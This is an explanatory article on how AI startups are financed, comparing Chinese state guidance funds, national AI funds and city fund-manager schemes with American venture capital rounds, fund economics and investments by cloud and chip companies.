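# How AI startups are financed in China and the United States: state-directed capital and venture capital compared

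## What are venture capital, government guidance funds and national champions?

A startup is a young company that spends money on a product for years before the product earns much. Artificial intelligence (AI) startups in both China and the United States fund those years by selling shares to investors. American startups sell mostly to private funds and, increasingly, to large technology companies such as the chip designer Nvidia, while Chinese startups raise much of their money from funds that the central government, provinces and cities set up or control.

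### Why a young AI company sells shares instead of borrowing

A bank earns only interest on a loan, however well the borrower does. Suppose a bank lends $1 million to each of ten companies at 8 percent a year. If one fails in the first year with nothing left to sell, the bank loses $1 million and collects $720,000 in interest from the other nine. Banks therefore look for borrowers that are very unlikely to fail, or that own buildings and machines the bank can seize if they do.

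A young technology company rarely fits either description. In *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China*, the economists Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) point to its lack of tangible assets and to the difficulty outsiders have in learning what its founders know about its prospects. An AI company may also have to spend heavily on computing before it can tell whether a model will be any good. If it rents the machines, that spending gives it nothing that a lender could sell.

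Equity finance, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *SBA Small Business Investment Company Program* (2021), is money that a company raises in exchange for a share of its ownership, with no debt and no date for repayment. The investor can lose the whole stake but can also gain many times its value. Venture capital (VC) is equity finance for young private companies, from funds that expect a few large successes to cover many losses. For example, a fund might put $10 million into each of ten companies. If six fail and return nothing, three return exactly what the fund paid, and one returns twenty times as much, the fund gets back $230 million on its $100 million. Without the one big winner, it would have recovered only $30 million of the $90 million it put into the other nine. Venture investors therefore care a lot about how large a company could become and accept a high chance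 that it fails.

### Who supplies the money and who decides

Most venture funds are limited partnerships. The limited partners are outside investors, such as pension funds, who supply most of the money. The general partner is the manager who picks the companies, sits in on their decisions and later sells the shares. The general partner usually takes a yearly fee of 2 percent of the money, plus 20 percent of the profits.

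The Fudan University economist Lan gives an example in *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. A limited partner puts 1 million yuan into a two-year fund, and the manager charges a fee of 20,000 yuan a year. If the fund loses half the money, the manager still keeps 40,000 yuan in fees and the limited partner gets 460,000 back. If the fund makes 500,000, the limited partner first recovers the original million plus an agreed baseline return, typically 8 percent a year, or 160,000 here. After that return and the fees, 300,000 of the profit remains. The manager takes a fifth of it, 60,000, for a total of 100,000 including fees, and the limited partner gets 1.4 million. The profit share gives the manager a reason to look for successful investments. The fee is a weaker incentive because it grows with the size of the fund, whatever the results.

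A venture capital fund typically lasts seven to ten years, and then the manager has to wind it up and distribute the proceeds. The fund therefore needs an exit, which is a sale of its shares, usually through a stock-market listing or the purchase of the company by a larger one. A fund can own a tenth of a successful company and still have nothing to distribute until someone buys its stake. When companies stop listing, limited partners get no cash back and have less to put into the next fund.

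According to Cheng and colleagues, managers usually bargain for the power, in the meantime, to hold a majority of the votes without a majority of the shares, limit the startup's access to other sources of money, and stop funding it between rounds. A founder who disappoints the investors may therefore not get the next round.

### What the state adds

A government guidance fund is a Chinese investment fund that a central or local government sets up to steer public and other money into industries it chooses. The Han Kun lawyers 王, 董 and 丁 (2018) observed in *市场化 GP ─ 如何与政府引导基金和谐共舞*, a guide for fund managers who take such money, that no Chinese law or regulation defined the term. Officials now prefer "government investment fund". China's working rules on where these funds may invest, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), use that term for funds that governments at any level finance through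 their budgets, alone or with other investors, and that use equity and similar market methods to draw capital into chosen industries. A fund is national if the State Council, China's cabinet, approved it and the central treasury pays into it. Otherwise it is local.

Unlike a subsidy, an investment by a government guidance fund gives the government a stake in the company. A city that gives a company 10 million yuan doesn't get the money back, however well the company does, but if the city's fund buys shares for the same sum, the city has an asset. Under the Finance Ministry's 2015 rules, *政府投资基金暂行管理办法*, officials record the stake in the government's accounts and adjust its value each year for gains and losses. The government shares losses with the other investors, up to the amount it put in. It may give up some of its profit to attract them, but it may not promise them their money back or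 a minimum return. In practice, however, government sponsors sometimes take on other investors' losses, according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a study of hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

Unlike a private fund, a guidance fund has what Luong and colleagues describe as a dual mandate, to earn a return and to advance industrial policy. The two goals can conflict. In Xiamen, a port city in the south-east, the rules described by 王 and colleagues allowed the city's guidance fund to give partners half of its profit on money they had invested in Xiamen companies, and 80 percent of its profit on anything they invested there beyond the required amount. An investor interested only in returns would have no reason to give up profit because of where a company is located. 王 and colleagues also found that some guidance funds asked for a veto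 over investments that strayed from policy. Managers resisted, partly because a limited partner who takes part in decisions may lose the legal protection that caps its losses.

Most guidance funds, Lan writes, act as funds of funds. They invest as limited partners in other funds, whose managers choose the companies. To attract several yuan of outside money for each public yuan, government sponsors commonly aim to raise 70 to 80 percent of a fund from outsiders. Officials call these contributions "social capital", which sounds private but includes all money from outside government budgets, even money from state-owned companies and state banks, according to a translator's note to *Guiding Opinions of the General Office of the State Council* (2025), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A fund that appears to combine public and private investment can therefore consist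 entirely of state money. "State-linked capital" is a safer term for all money from governments, state-owned companies, state banks and the funds they control.

Officials also describe guidance funds as "patient capital", money that can wait ten years or more for a return. They argue that a company working on a difficult technology may need longer than a private fund can give it. However, guidance funds invest through partnerships with fixed lives, which can limit how long the money stays invested.

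### From American loan guarantees to Chinese equity funds

The American government backed venture investing long before China had guidance funds. In the 1950s the Federal Reserve told Congress that growing small businesses could not find enough long-term money, and Congress responded with the Small Business Investment Act of 1958. Under this programme, the Small Business Administration, a federal agency, licenses privately owned funds and guarantees their debts, so that they can borrow cheaply to add to the money they have raised themselves. Private managers choose the companies and, mostly, the industries. At first the agency could support the funds only through debt, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2023) recounts, and Congress added a form of support closer to equity in 1992. The programme still runs, and in the year to September 2021 its funds invested nearly $7.1 billion in 1,080 small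 businesses, about $2.4 billion of it borrowed with the government's guarantee, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Starting in the 1980s, Chinese local governments set up state-owned venture companies that invested public money directly. The public-administration scholars 程 and 郭 (2019) judge in *创业投资政府引导基金* that these companies gave startups too little support, allocated capital badly and earned poor returns. As a remedy, officials borrowed the idea of the guidance fund from abroad. Beijing created the first one in 2002 for cash-starved startups in Zhongguancun, its technology district, according to Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About the State's Role in China's Private Investment* (2020). Ten central ministries and commissions endorsed such funds in 2005. In 2007 a revised law gave limited partnerships a firm legal basis, and in 2008 the State Council issued a national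 framework for guidance funds.

Even so, the funds stayed small until the mid-2010s, when a budget reform did the most to change this. Chinese cities had long competed for companies with tax rebates and cash subsidies, partly funded by borrowing outside the official budget. In August 2014 the national legislature amended the Budget Law. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Budget Law of the People's Republic of China (Amended in 2014)* (2014) requires all government revenue and spending to be in the budget, and Article 13 forbids spending outside it. That December the State Council also barred local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. But local officials' promotions still depended partly on economic growth, and Lan adds that money a city left unspent for two years could now go to a higher level of government. Officials needed a permitted way to spend on companies, and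 equity investment was one. In 2015 the city of Wuhan announced that industrial development money should go into equity investments instead of subsidies, and the finance department of Hunan province made a similar statement.

Guidance funds managed about 40 billion yuan in 2013, 212 billion in 2014, 337 billion in 2015 and more than 1 trillion in 2016, according to figures Lan cites from Zero2IPO, a Chinese data company. The Budget Law cannot explain all of this growth, because it took effect only on January 1, 2015, after the first big jump. The central government launched a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and the 140 billion yuan raised in its first round may account for most of that year's rise. Luong and colleagues also name other causes, including loose regulation and local officials copying one another. Still, Cheng and colleagues found that cities that had relied more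 on subsidies before the reform expanded their venture investing more after it, which is good evidence that the law led them to invest more.

Totals for guidance funds are uncertain. Lan cites two estimates for June 2019. Zero2IPO counted 1,686 funds with 4 trillion yuan, while ChinaVenture, a rival data company, counted 1,311 with 2 trillion. Announced sizes are even less reliable. Luong and colleagues report that by early 2020 the funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan of a combined target of 11 trillion ($1.55 trillion).

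### The 2017 AI plan and the "national team"

A national champion is a company that a government favours as its country's leader in an industry. In AI the label goes back to 2017. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (translated in DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'*, 2017). The plan praises the socialist system's ability to "concentrate forces to do major undertakings", but its next principle, "Market-Dominant", leaves the choice of technical route to companies. The section on finance likewise calls for state money to guide and the market to dominate, and it includes venture funds among the channels.

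In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology named four companies to lead AI development in one field each: Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech. Meng and Dai of the *South China Morning Post* called them China's first batch of national champions in AI (*China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'*). SenseTime, a computer-vision company, joined the national team in 2018, and by August 2019 the team had 15 members.

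Membership mainly brings access rather than money. Under the ministry's 2019 rules, in CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work* (2019), each company is the main source of funding for its own "open innovation platform", a set of data, software and tools that smaller firms can use. In principle each field has one platform, and the ministry can close one that fails in its duties or does social harm. As examples of access, DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019) mentions space to test driverless cars for Baidu, public medical data for Tencent, and a way into the court system for iFlytek. The article plays down the favouritism and presents the scheme as a way to open the field to smaller firms. That is only half convincing, because the article also describes the chosen companies as writing the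 standards that everybody else has to use. The ministry mostly picked companies that were already leaders, and the four firms of 2017 were established, successful businesses before they received the status.

### Is China concentrated and the United States diffuse?

A common hypothesis is that investment is more concentrated in China than in the United States. On this view, the Chinese state gathers capital and directs it to a few strategic technologies and favoured companies, while in the United States many independent investors back many different ideas and nobody is in charge. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, drew a similar contrast in a passage quoted by American Moment, an American policy group. It said that guidance funds have a mandate to focus on strategic technologies, while Silicon Valley has drifted towards consumer companies that turn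 a profit sooner. The hypothesis is imprecise because "concentrated" can mean at least four things.

- Few investors: a small number of people or institutions decide who gets money.
- Few recipients: most of the money goes to a small number of companies.
- Few places: the money, or the companies that receive it, cluster in a handful of cities.
- Few goals: investors pursue the same technologies, or the same policy aims, even if they never consult one another.

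A country's startup investment can be concentrated in one respect and spread out in others. If two hundred cities each set up a fund and every fund invests in chip makers, there are many investors in many places with a single goal. If hundreds of private funds independently seek shares in the same three companies, there are many investors but few recipients. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) found that China's government funds are spread more evenly across the country than its private ones, which is evidence against the simple picture that state capital is more concentrated than private capital.

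Institutions that the Chinese state controls or partly owns accounted for more than 80 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity and venture funds in the first half of 2024, according to *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (杨, 2025). Most of that money ultimately belongs to the state, which can be counted as one investor or as many. There are more than 2,000 government funds, according to the same article, and the governments behind them have their own budgets and growth goals and are often rivals. In its January 2025 guidelines, the State Council warned these funds against "homogenized competition", which CSET's translators explain as local governments trying to attract the same technology companies with similar offers.

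## How does Chinese state money reach an AI startup?

Chinese governments usually invest in startups through intermediate funds. Beraja and colleagues matched 1,863 government funds with company registration records and found that 82 percent of the funds' transactions, and 73 percent of their money, went into intermediate funds. Many of those invested in other funds, so the researchers had to trace the money four layers down to link more than 90 percent of the investments to particular companies. The two percentages imply that a government fund's average direct investment in a company was about 1.7 times the size of its average payment into another fund.

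The Chinese state has invested in the model developers DeepSeek and Zhipu and the robot maker Unitree, according to Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*. Chen says public capital flows through national funds, local investment companies, state-owned enterprises and privately managed funds. A startup can therefore have the state among its owners even if its founders have never dealt with an official.

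Direct state shareholdings are common too. KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy* reports that about one in three Chinese startups received money directly from state-owned investors between 2019 and 2023. The figure comes from internal data at the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital, so outsiders can't check it. According to the article, state-backed industrial funds in Beijing and Shanghai now lead the shareholder lists of AI startups, a field that US dollar funds used to dominate.

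### From a budget into a fund

The money starts in a government budget. In Fujian province, the finance department's *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025) lets the province draw on three budgets: the general budget, funded mostly by taxes; one funded mostly by land sales; and one funded by profits from state-owned companies. The province can pay a fund directly or have a state-owned company invest the money on its behalf.

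Under the State Council General Office's *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the High-Quality Development of Government Investment Funds* (January 2025), provinces and cities approve their own funds, but counties need permission from a higher government. The State Council tightened the rules in June 2026 with Document 54, a directive on the whole private fund industry. Counties and districts can in principle no longer set up new funds, according to *从扩规模到提质量* (2026), by the credit-rating agency Dagong.

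The national working rules that several ministries issued in December 2025, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, require a department that proposes a fund to ask the planning office at its own level of government whether the fund's chosen industries fit national policy. Each province also draws up a list of priority fields, which it can in principle change only once a year. A fund may not guarantee a company's debts or disguise a loan as a purchase of shares, either of which would leave the government with debts outside its official accounts.

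These checks could make provinces' goals more alike, because every list has to fit the same national catalogues and plans. The same rules direct officials to avoid following fads and to wind up or merge funds that overlap. An AI fund easily fits the national catalogue, so the warning against duplication matters more, but it is harder to enforce.

Officials' power over individual investments varies. According to Beraja and colleagues, a government agency typically acts as general partner of the government's own fund and keeps a veto over investments so that they serve national and regional aims. Under Fujian's rules, by contrast, departments generally take no part in investment decisions and name no projects. The State Council's guidelines let departments monitor where the money goes and appoint observers. Even without a veto, officials have a lot of influence because they choose the manager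 and the permitted industries before the fund looks at any company.

### The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund

On December 26, 2025, China's central government launched its largest venture investing effort, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of central money. The Finance Ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, set up the fund. An earlier national guidance fund for small technology companies started in 2007 with 1 billion yuan, according to China Policy's *launching a National Venture Capital Guidance Fund*. The new fund's money comes from special sovereign bonds with very long terms, as Bloomberg's *China starts state-backed venture funds to support tech startups* reported, so the Finance Ministry did not have to take it from one year's tax revenue.

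Officials want the fund to reach 1 trillion yuan, with the rest coming from local governments, state-owned companies, financial institutions and private investors. A national fund company invests in three regional funds, which invest mainly in sub-funds that buy shares in startups. The regional funds cover the area around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area, which includes Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Hong Kong. At the launch, the regional funds had signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 individual projects. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds.

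State-controlled firms manage all three regional funds. China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) names them as CICC Capital for the Beijing region, SDIC Unity Capital for the Yangtze delta and Shenzhen Capital Group for the Greater Bay Area. Much of China's technology industry is already in these regions, so central venture money may end up more geographically concentrated than local government funds, which are spread fairly evenly across the country.

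The fund's terms address several complaints about private venture capital. It will last 20 years, ten for investing and ten for selling its stakes, at least twice as long as a typical private fund. At least 70 percent of its money must go to startups at or soon after the seed stage, when a company may have only an idea and a few staff. According to Bloomberg's report on the officials' briefing, the fund will target companies worth no more than 500 million yuan (about $70 million), and no deal may exceed 50 million yuan.

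The fund can put at most 50 million yuan into a startup, which buys roughly a tenth of a company at the highest valuation it allows. These caps keep the money away from famous companies that can raise it elsewhere, including China's leading model developers, which are worth far more. According to Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025), the fund is meant to fill gaps in hard tech that needs a lot of capital and many years. However, a chip designer or a company training large models could spend 50 million yuan very quickly. Finance Ministry officials compare the fund to an angel investor, someone who pays for a company's first steps, and expect it to build up a stock of good companies for later investors, according to Zhu's *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (2025). The plan therefore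 depends on later investors funding those companies.

### Following 100 yuan of central money

The published terms allow a rough estimate of how much other investors add to the central government's money. If the national company puts all its 100 billion yuan into the three regional funds, and each fund reaches the 50 billion minimum that officials expect, the funds will hold 150 billion, including 50 billion from other investors. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) gives 50 billion as the total for all three funds, but Bloomberg and the other China Daily article give it as the size of each, and a total of 50 billion would be less than the central government's own contribution.

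Ouyang also reports that the average sub-fund may be no larger than 1 billion yuan. Six hundred sub-funds of that size would hold 600 billion. Leaving out fees and the regional funds' direct investments, 100 yuan of central money would therefore pass through the system like this:

| Layer | Money at this layer | Who adds money | Who can stop an investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| National fund company | 100 yuan | Nobody else | The two ministries, which set the policy direction |
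| Regional fund | 150 yuan | Local governments, state-owned companies, banks, insurers | The state-controlled manager, which picks the sub-funds |
| Sub-fund | 600 yuan | Cities, state-owned companies, private investors | The sub-fund's manager, and any investor that has bargained for a veto |
| Startup | Part of the 600 yuan | Other investors in the same round | The founders and existing shareholders, who can turn the money down |

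Suppose one sub-fund pays 50 million yuan for a tenth of an AI startup. One sixth of that, about 8.3 million yuan, is central money, so the central government indirectly owns about 1.7 percent of the company. It has almost no say as a shareholder, but it influences the investment beforehand through rules on which industries, stages and sizes of company the sub-funds may back.

Other investors could have more influence than the central government. A regional fund is not allowed to be the largest investor in any sub-fund, so if it holds a quarter, as in this example, another investor must hold more. If that investor is a city, it can ask for its own conditions, such as a veto. According to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025), the national fund itself requires no local investment, but that commitment does not prevent a sub-fund's other investors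 from requiring it.

The calculation also casts doubt on the 1 trillion yuan target. Reaching it through sub-funds alone would take 1,000 of them at the maximum average size of 1 billion yuan, but officials have announced "more than 600". The target may also include money that other investors put into the same companies alongside the sub-funds.

In 2025 state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity, according to data Chen cites. If the outside money in the example had the same mix, fewer than 50 of the 500 added yuan would come from private sources. Officials' multiples measure how much money was added to the government's, but not whether those investors would have backed the same startups without it.

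### A shorter route: the national AI fund

The central government also has a fund only for AI, with fewer layers between the state and the company. The National AI Industry Investment Fund was registered in Shanghai in January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It has two partners, according to company records cited in The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. One is the third phase of the national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, and the other is Guozhitou, an investment manager under a Shanghai state asset company. Guozhitou also runs the AI fund, according to Fundable, a database of startup investors. Money therefore passes from the chip fund to the AI fund, which can buy shares in a company directly.

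China's industry and finance ministries guided the creation of the fund, which is for early-stage AI projects, according to McKay's *Inside China's State-Backed $8.2 Billion AI Investment Strategy*. Its mandate covers computing power, data, algorithms and applications, with special attention to embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. Zhang Jianhua, the ministry official who oversees the fund, said embodied AI was an effective way to turn AI into products, according to Benzinga. Zhang also promised active support for companies in Shenzhen, although the fund is based in Shanghai.

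Fundable lists only one investment by the AI fund, in the robot maker Deep Robotics, though the list is probably incomplete. The deal fits the emphasis on embodied AI, but it isn't enough to show how the fund will divide its 60 billion yuan. The fund would need 1,200 deals to spend that sum at 50 million yuan each, the limit for the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. It therefore looks better suited to companies that have outgrown investments of that size, although officials use the term "early-stage". It is also the clearest case of concentrated state capital, because it is a central fund with two partners that invests in one technology.

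### How cities choose fund managers

Most government funds are local, and cities have changed their terms to take more risk. Xiamen, in Fujian, once rewarded fund managers for investing in the city. Its new measures, published in May 2025 as *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施*, provide for two funds of 5 billion yuan each.

One fund invests in industries including AI, biomedicine and the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese policy term for businesses based on drones and other low-flying aircraft. The city will choose three to five investment firms as partners and rank them on how well their investments develop local industry, how well they serve companies and how many projects they bring to the city. A firm's ranking affects how much public money it gets next. This gives managers a stronger reason to pay attention to the city's aims than a yearly fee does, but it also rewards them for results that may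 be unrelated to profit.

The other fund is for science and technology startups. At least 30 percent of it must go directly into companies at the seed or start-up stage. The city relaxed three limits for these investments: public money may make up to 70 percent of a sub-fund, a sub-fund may last up to 12 years, and its managers may quickly approve investments of up to 5 million yuan by themselves.

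When a government supplies 25 percent of a fund, outside investors add three yuan for each public yuan. At Xiamen's 70 percent limit, they add only 0.43 yuan. Xiamen is accepting less outside money in order to reach younger companies, presumably because outside investors won't fund them at the usual ratio. The State Council's guidelines allow this because they let governments contribute a larger share to venture funds than to other industry funds, and wait longer for results.

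Shanghai works on a larger scale. The city has three funds of funds, one each for chips, biomedicine and AI, managed by a subsidiary of a city-owned investment company. The funds invited applications in July 2025 and six months later announced 17 winners from 53 applicants, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The city planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into sub-funds with a combined size of 22.89 billion, or about a fifth of the money.

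Six of the 17 winners were AI sub-funds, with about 1.57 billion yuan from the city. Their planned total size was 5.8 yuan for each yuan from the city, compared with 3.9 in biomedicine. Outside investors may have been keener on AI, or the city may have chosen to take a smaller share. Guidance funds have often failed to reach their planned size.

In this scheme, the six managers choose the startups, not the city, so an AI founder in Shanghai has to convince one of them. When the city announced its choice of managers, they had already identified 44 possible AI investments, all in Shanghai according to the city, in areas such as basic models, robotics and AI for science. A founder who waited for the announcement may therefore have been late.

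### Requirements to invest locally

The Chinese term for a local-investment requirement is *fantou*, literally "return investment". A sub-fund that takes a city's money agrees to invest a set multiple of it in that city's companies. Suppose a city puts 100 million yuan into a 500 million yuan sub-fund with a multiple of 1.5. The manager must then invest 150 million in that city and can invest the other 350 million anywhere. If three cities each contribute on those terms, the manager must invest 450 million in the three cities and can invest only the remaining 50 million anywhere.

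A manager who can't find enough good local companies can instead persuade a company from elsewhere to open an office or factory in the city. Many funds therefore worked as recruitment tools. CSET's introduction to the State Council guidelines mentions local governments using such funds to poach companies and talent from their neighbours. A startup that takes this money may end up running a second site that it would not otherwise have chosen.

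The January 2025 guidelines were meant to change this. They bar governments from setting up investment funds to attract companies, and they encourage governments to drop restrictions on where funds and managers register. They only encourage governments to reduce or eliminate the local-investment multiple, so a city can keep its multiple without breaking the rules.

Cities have good reason to keep it. Their own budgets pay for the funds, and if the companies grow elsewhere, the jobs and tax revenue go there too. Without some local benefit, many cities might contribute less, and total state venture funding could fall. The central government objects that the country gains nothing when a company moves from one city to another, and loses if every city ends up with a weak version of the same industry. Both arguments are sound, because the costs and benefits fall on different governments.

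More recent deals suggest that the aim has persisted without the explicit rule. In November 2026 CM Venture Capital, a Shanghai firm that invests for multinationals such as Samsung and BASF, signed agreements to launch new yuan funds with development zones in Hohhot, in northern China, and Liuyang, in Hunan. According to Yicai's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*, the partners plan to bring hard-tech projects into industrial production, and the head of the Hohhot zone said the goal was to develop industries that suit local resources and plans. Yicai mentions no multiple, but Hohhot wanted companies as well as returns, as Xiamen does when it ranks its managers on the projects they bring in.

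If cities abandoned the requirement, state money would probably become more geographically concentrated, because managers free to invest anywhere would find more AI startups in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou than in Hohhot.

### Fewer layers and fewer managers

The guidelines also encourage venture funds to invest through sub-funds, but sub-funds should in principle buy shares in companies directly, which would end the practice of passing money through several further funds. One government should not set up two funds for the same industry. Management fees should generally depend on the money investors have paid in or the amount actually invested, so a manager gains less from announcing a large fund and leaving the money idle. Local governments may not borrow illegally to pay their share, or force state-owned companies and financial institutions to contribute.

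Managers are also supposed to win their positions through open competition, but the number of possible competitors is shrinking. Since Document 54, local regulators have to assess a new fund manager before it can register as a business. They ask who its investors will be, but investors want to know that the manager will qualify before committing, according to *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem* (Yue, 2026). In June 2026, no private equity or venture manager completed registration, for the first time since the system began 12 years earlier. Teams backed by state-owned companies pass more easily because investors have already promised them money. State-backed managers, just over a third of the total, already run 71 percent of the capital.

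The guidelines describe a system in which governments set the direction and professional managers choose the companies. If most of those managers work for state-backed firms, their choices may be less independent. A startup that one manager turns down may then find that the next has similar owners and a similar list of industries.

### Computing vouchers, loans and cheap premises

Some public support reaches AI startups without any sale of shares. Several Chinese cities issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting the processors it needs to train or run AI models. If a voucher covers 30 percent of a 10 million yuan bill, the startup saves 3 million yuan. Vouchers also create demand for the data centres that accept them, which are often local.

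State banks are under pressure to lend more to technology companies. In 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology, the central bank and six other departments issued a policy to build a "technology-finance system" more quickly, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026). But a startup with no profits and little property is still a risky borrower, so loans are more useful to companies that already have customers.

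Local governments also offer low-rent premises and, in some places, cheap power. Zhou Min, the founder of CM Venture Capital, told Yicai that Hohhot's relatively low electricity prices could attract semiconductor and materials companies. Zhou added that local state investors provide "application uses", or places to try out a new product. A robotics startup may benefit more from a city-owned factory or hospital that agrees to test its machines than from a somewhat larger investment, because it can then show other investors that it has a first customer.

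## How does an American AI startup get funded, and what does government contribute?

An American AI founder can go from a first outside investment to a stock-market listing without dealing with a government fund. Private investors and large technology companies decide which startups grow. The federal government mostly contributes research money, contracts and tax breaks, though it also began buying shares in 2025.

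### From seed to late rounds

Startups raise money in rounds, each of which usually pays for a year or two of work. The seed round comes first, and investors call the later rounds Series A, B, C and so on. A company typically needs a working product with some users to raise a Series A and fast-growing sales to raise a Series B. From Series C on, the money mostly pays for expansion. Investors set a new share price in each round.

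The median seed round in the first half of 2026 was $3 million, according to the *Venture Monitor* (2026), a quarterly report by the data company PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body.

| Round | Amount raised | Value before the round, all startups | Value before the round, AI startups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | $19.4 million | $64 million | $83 million |
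| Series B | $40 million | $188 million | $267 million |
| Series C | $74 million | $546 million | $648 million |
| Series D or later | $150 million | $2.0 billion | $4.25 billion |

Based on these figures, new investors appear to buy about 23 percent of a company at Series A and only 7 percent at Series D. Because each round shrinks existing investors' shares, a fund that bought a tenth of a company at Series A and skipped the next three rounds would then own about 6.8 percent. China's National Venture Capital Guidance Fund may back only companies worth up to about $70 million, less than the typical American AI startup is worth before its Series A.

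Specialist investors dominate the earliest stage of funding. Y Combinator is an accelerator, which invests in startups in batches and trains their founders. *资本即产能* (克侠, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Y Combinator took part in 221 seed rounds in the third quarter of 2026, while the next most active investor took part in 31.

The biggest AI developers fall far outside the table's range. In May 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including $15 billion that investors had committed earlier. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan writes in the *Venture Monitor* that deals with the leading AI companies increasingly resemble private infrastructure finance, with very large investments and long waits for returns. Other venture managers still spread their money over many young companies.

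### Why venture funds need very large winners

Suppose a fund makes 30 investments of $10 million each. Twenty return nothing, nine return twice their cost, and one returns 50 times its cost. The fund gets back $180 million from the nine and $500 million from the one, or about 2.3 times the $300 million it invested. If that one had also returned nothing, the fund would get back 0.6 times its money.

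The limited partners earn less than that. To have $300 million left to invest after ten years of 2 percent fees, the manager must raise $375 million. The profit on that sum is $305 million, the manager takes a fifth of it, and the limited partners receive $619 million, about 1.65 times what they paid in. NVCA (2026) found that the median company that listed in 2025 did so 7.85 years after its first venture round, a record. Over eight years, 1.65 times is a return of about 6.5 percent a year, so even a fund with a fifty-fold winner can earn its investors less than American shares have returned on average over the long run.

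The return on the best investment matters much more than the number of failures. If the manager rescued five of the 20 failures, so that each returned its cost, the fund would gain $50 million, the same as if the winner returned 55 times its cost instead of 50.

At the median AI valuation for Series A, $10 million buys roughly a tenth of a startup. If later rounds cut that stake to 6.8 percent, the company has to be worth about $7.4 billion at exit for the fund to collect its $500 million. A $200 million sale, which most founders would consider a great success, would bring the fund $13.5 million. So managers ask whether the market is big enough for a company worth many billions, and whether the startup can reach that value before the fund has to close.

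This arithmetic works against some useful companies. A firm that sells excellent software to a few hundred specialist clinics can't become worth billions. A technology that needs 15 years of laboratory work won't pay off within a ten-year fund, and a product that mainly benefits people who don't pay for it, such as a free dataset, earns too little. Rick Zullo, who runs the early-stage firm Equal Ventures, says in a *Venture Monitor* interview that strong, growing companies in unfashionable sectors "end up looking like zombies in venture portfolios".

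Some of these companies can grow from their own sales or raise money from a smaller fund. Zullo says a billion-dollar exit can transform a firm the size of Equal Ventures. The same exit hardly matters to Andreessen Horowitz, which raised about $15 billion in January 2026, according to 克侠. If it held a tenth of each company at exit, its companies would have to sell for a total of $150 billion just to return that money. Funds of at least $500 million raised 78 percent of American venture money in the first nine months of 2026, according to NVCA (2026), so most new money is in funds that need very large exits. Venture funds can therefore end up pursuing the same goals and funding a small number of companies without ever coordinating.

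### Corporate investors and the money that comes back

Large technology companies have reasons to invest that venture funds don't. In 2023, according to 财联社's *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), Amazon committed an initial $1.25 billion to Anthropic as part of a planned $4 billion. In return, Anthropic agreed to use Amazon as the main cloud provider for its key work and to offer Claude to Amazon's cloud customers. By the end of 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and in 2026 it bought $10 billion of preferred stock.

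Anthropic has in turn promised to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's services over the coming years, and at least $121.3 billion on those of Google, its other large corporate investor. The commitment to Amazon is about six times Amazon's investment. Both companies hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so any influence they have comes mainly from the contracts and from Anthropic's need for their computing.

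NVCA calls this pattern a capital recycling loop. A cloud company records its payment to the startup as an investment, then records the same money as revenue when the startup buys computing from it. Suppose a cloud company buys $1 billion of a startup's shares, and the startup spends $800 million of that on the investor's machines, which cost $500 million to run. The investor makes $300 million, so the shares effectively cost it $700 million. It can therefore pay more for them than a venture fund, which gets nothing back until exit. This discount exists only if the startup would otherwise have bought its computing from another company.

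Startups can also receive part of an investment as computing. Microsoft, OpenAI's earliest large corporate investor, supplied much of its funding as cloud services. When the two companies revised their deal in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Alibaba has reportedly made similar investments in China, paying for some of its stakes in Chinese AI developers partly in cloud credits, according to Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, writing in The Wire China.

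Nvidia can benefit from its investments without a purchase clause, because AI developers mostly run their models on its chips, including chips they rent from cloud companies. 克侠 reports that Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, and lists $30 billion for OpenAI, $10 billion for Anthropic and $2 billion for Elon Musk's xAI.

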